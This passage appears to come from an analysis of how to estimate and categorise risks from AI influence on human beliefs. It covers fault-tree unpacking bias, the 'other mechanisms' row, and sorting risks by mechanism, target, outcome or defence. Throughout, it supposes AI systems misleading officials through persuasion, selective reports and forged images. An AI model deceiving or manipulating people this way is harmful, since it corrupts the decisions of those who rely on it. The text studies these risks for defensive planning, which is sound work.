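Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 20%, with 12 points from mechanisms on an analyst's list and 8 from mechanisms nobody has thought of. If she puts the listed mechanisms at 18% and everything else at 2%, her total is right, but she will probably spend 90% of her budget on mechanisms that account for only 60% of the risk. She also can't count on the two errors canceling, because her overestimate of the listed mechanisms depends on how finely she divides them, while her underestimate of the rest depends on what she has failed to imagine.

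The usual remedy is to add a row for "other mechanisms", which reminds people that the list is incomplete and lets them include the missing risk in the total. But the shortened fault trees all had such a row, and people still assigned far too little to it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons, each of which would call for a different remedy. If the missing causes don't come to mind, it should help to ask people to think of more before they estimate. If people aren't sure which causes belong in "other", the branches need clearer definitions. If they trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important, they should be told that the tree is incomplete.

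Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories so that people compare possibilities described in similar detail. This would help with any known but neglected mechanisms in an "other" row, but it can't help with mechanisms nobody has thought of.

A better way to estimate the size of "other" is to start from a record of all failures, whatever their cause. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 dams fails when its reservoir first fills, which includes failures from causes that no engineer had listed. There is no comparable figure for disasters caused by AI influence, but an analyst could take a list of mechanisms from 2020 and count how many later incidents fit none of them. If three in ten didn't fit, a new list that gave "other" only 2% out of a 20% total would look much too low on that row. The count would still be weak evidence about rare disasters, because most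 recorded incidents are small.

Adding a row for "other" doesn't correct double counting, show when three listed influences are dangerous only together, or give researchers a mechanism to test. The amount of risk from each named mechanism is also uncertain. When Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, asked eight experts to rank several scenarios by risk, the experts disagreed widely about which were worst, largely because they disagreed about how effective persuasion would be.

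### Sorting by target, outcome or defence

Some of these problems come from sorting by mechanism rather than from sorting in general. An analyst could divide the same risk in other ways.

| Sort by | Question about the bridge | Main strength | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How could AI change the official's belief? | Suggests experiments | Combinations of influences |
| Target | Whose false belief could do damage, and what reaches that person? | Brings combinations together | One system that influences many targets |
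| Outcome | What damage could follow? | Includes causes that nobody foresaw | Slow changes, and disasters that haven't happened yet |
| Defence | Which check would stop it? | Shows what to build | Influence that no known check stops |

Sorting by target would have revealed the risk to the official's decision, because the analyst would have considered everything she will have seen by the time she decides and estimated a combined risk of 38.7%. Sorting by mechanism leads the analyst to assess the argument, the reports and the photograph separately and judge each harmless. A list of targets may also be easier to complete, since a town knows who has the authority to close its bridge, even if it can't predict every technique that might mislead them.

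This approach can make connected targets look separate. Suppose 50 officials each have a 1% chance of being misled. If their errors are unrelated, there is about a 39% chance that at least one is misled, but almost no chance that all of them are. If they all consult the same assistant and would make the same mistake, there is a 1% chance that all 50 are misled and a 99% chance that none are. The expected number of misled officials is one-half in both cases, so an analyst who reported only that average would miss the difference.

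Sorting by outcome works well for harms that people can count. Network Rail could add up its delayed trains without knowing whether the forged picture had worked as evidence or as a false perception. Counting the damage doesn't require a complete list of mechanisms. But it is hard to separate AI's contribution to an election result from everything else that moved voters. Outcomes are also a poor way to detect a gradual loss of independent judgement, which may do no visible damage for years.

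Sorting by defence groups different mechanisms together when the same check would stop them. For instance, an independent inspector could expose a forged photograph, a false sensor reading and a misleading selection of reports. This sorting is the most useful for someone deciding how to spend a budget. It would also have avoided the weak link between tactics and effects that Google DeepMind's researchers found, because its measure of success is whether people end up better informed. It doesn't cover influence that nobody has a good way to check, such as an honest-looking answer to an ethical question that has no agreed solution.

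An analyst could also combine two arrangements in a grid, with mechanisms down the side and targets across the top. She would be less likely to overlook a case, but the unpacking effect would probably get worse. Six mechanisms and five targets make 30 cells. If she won't enter less than 1% in any cell, and treats the cells as independent, her overall estimate will be at least 26%, even if she thinks all 30 are close to impossible.
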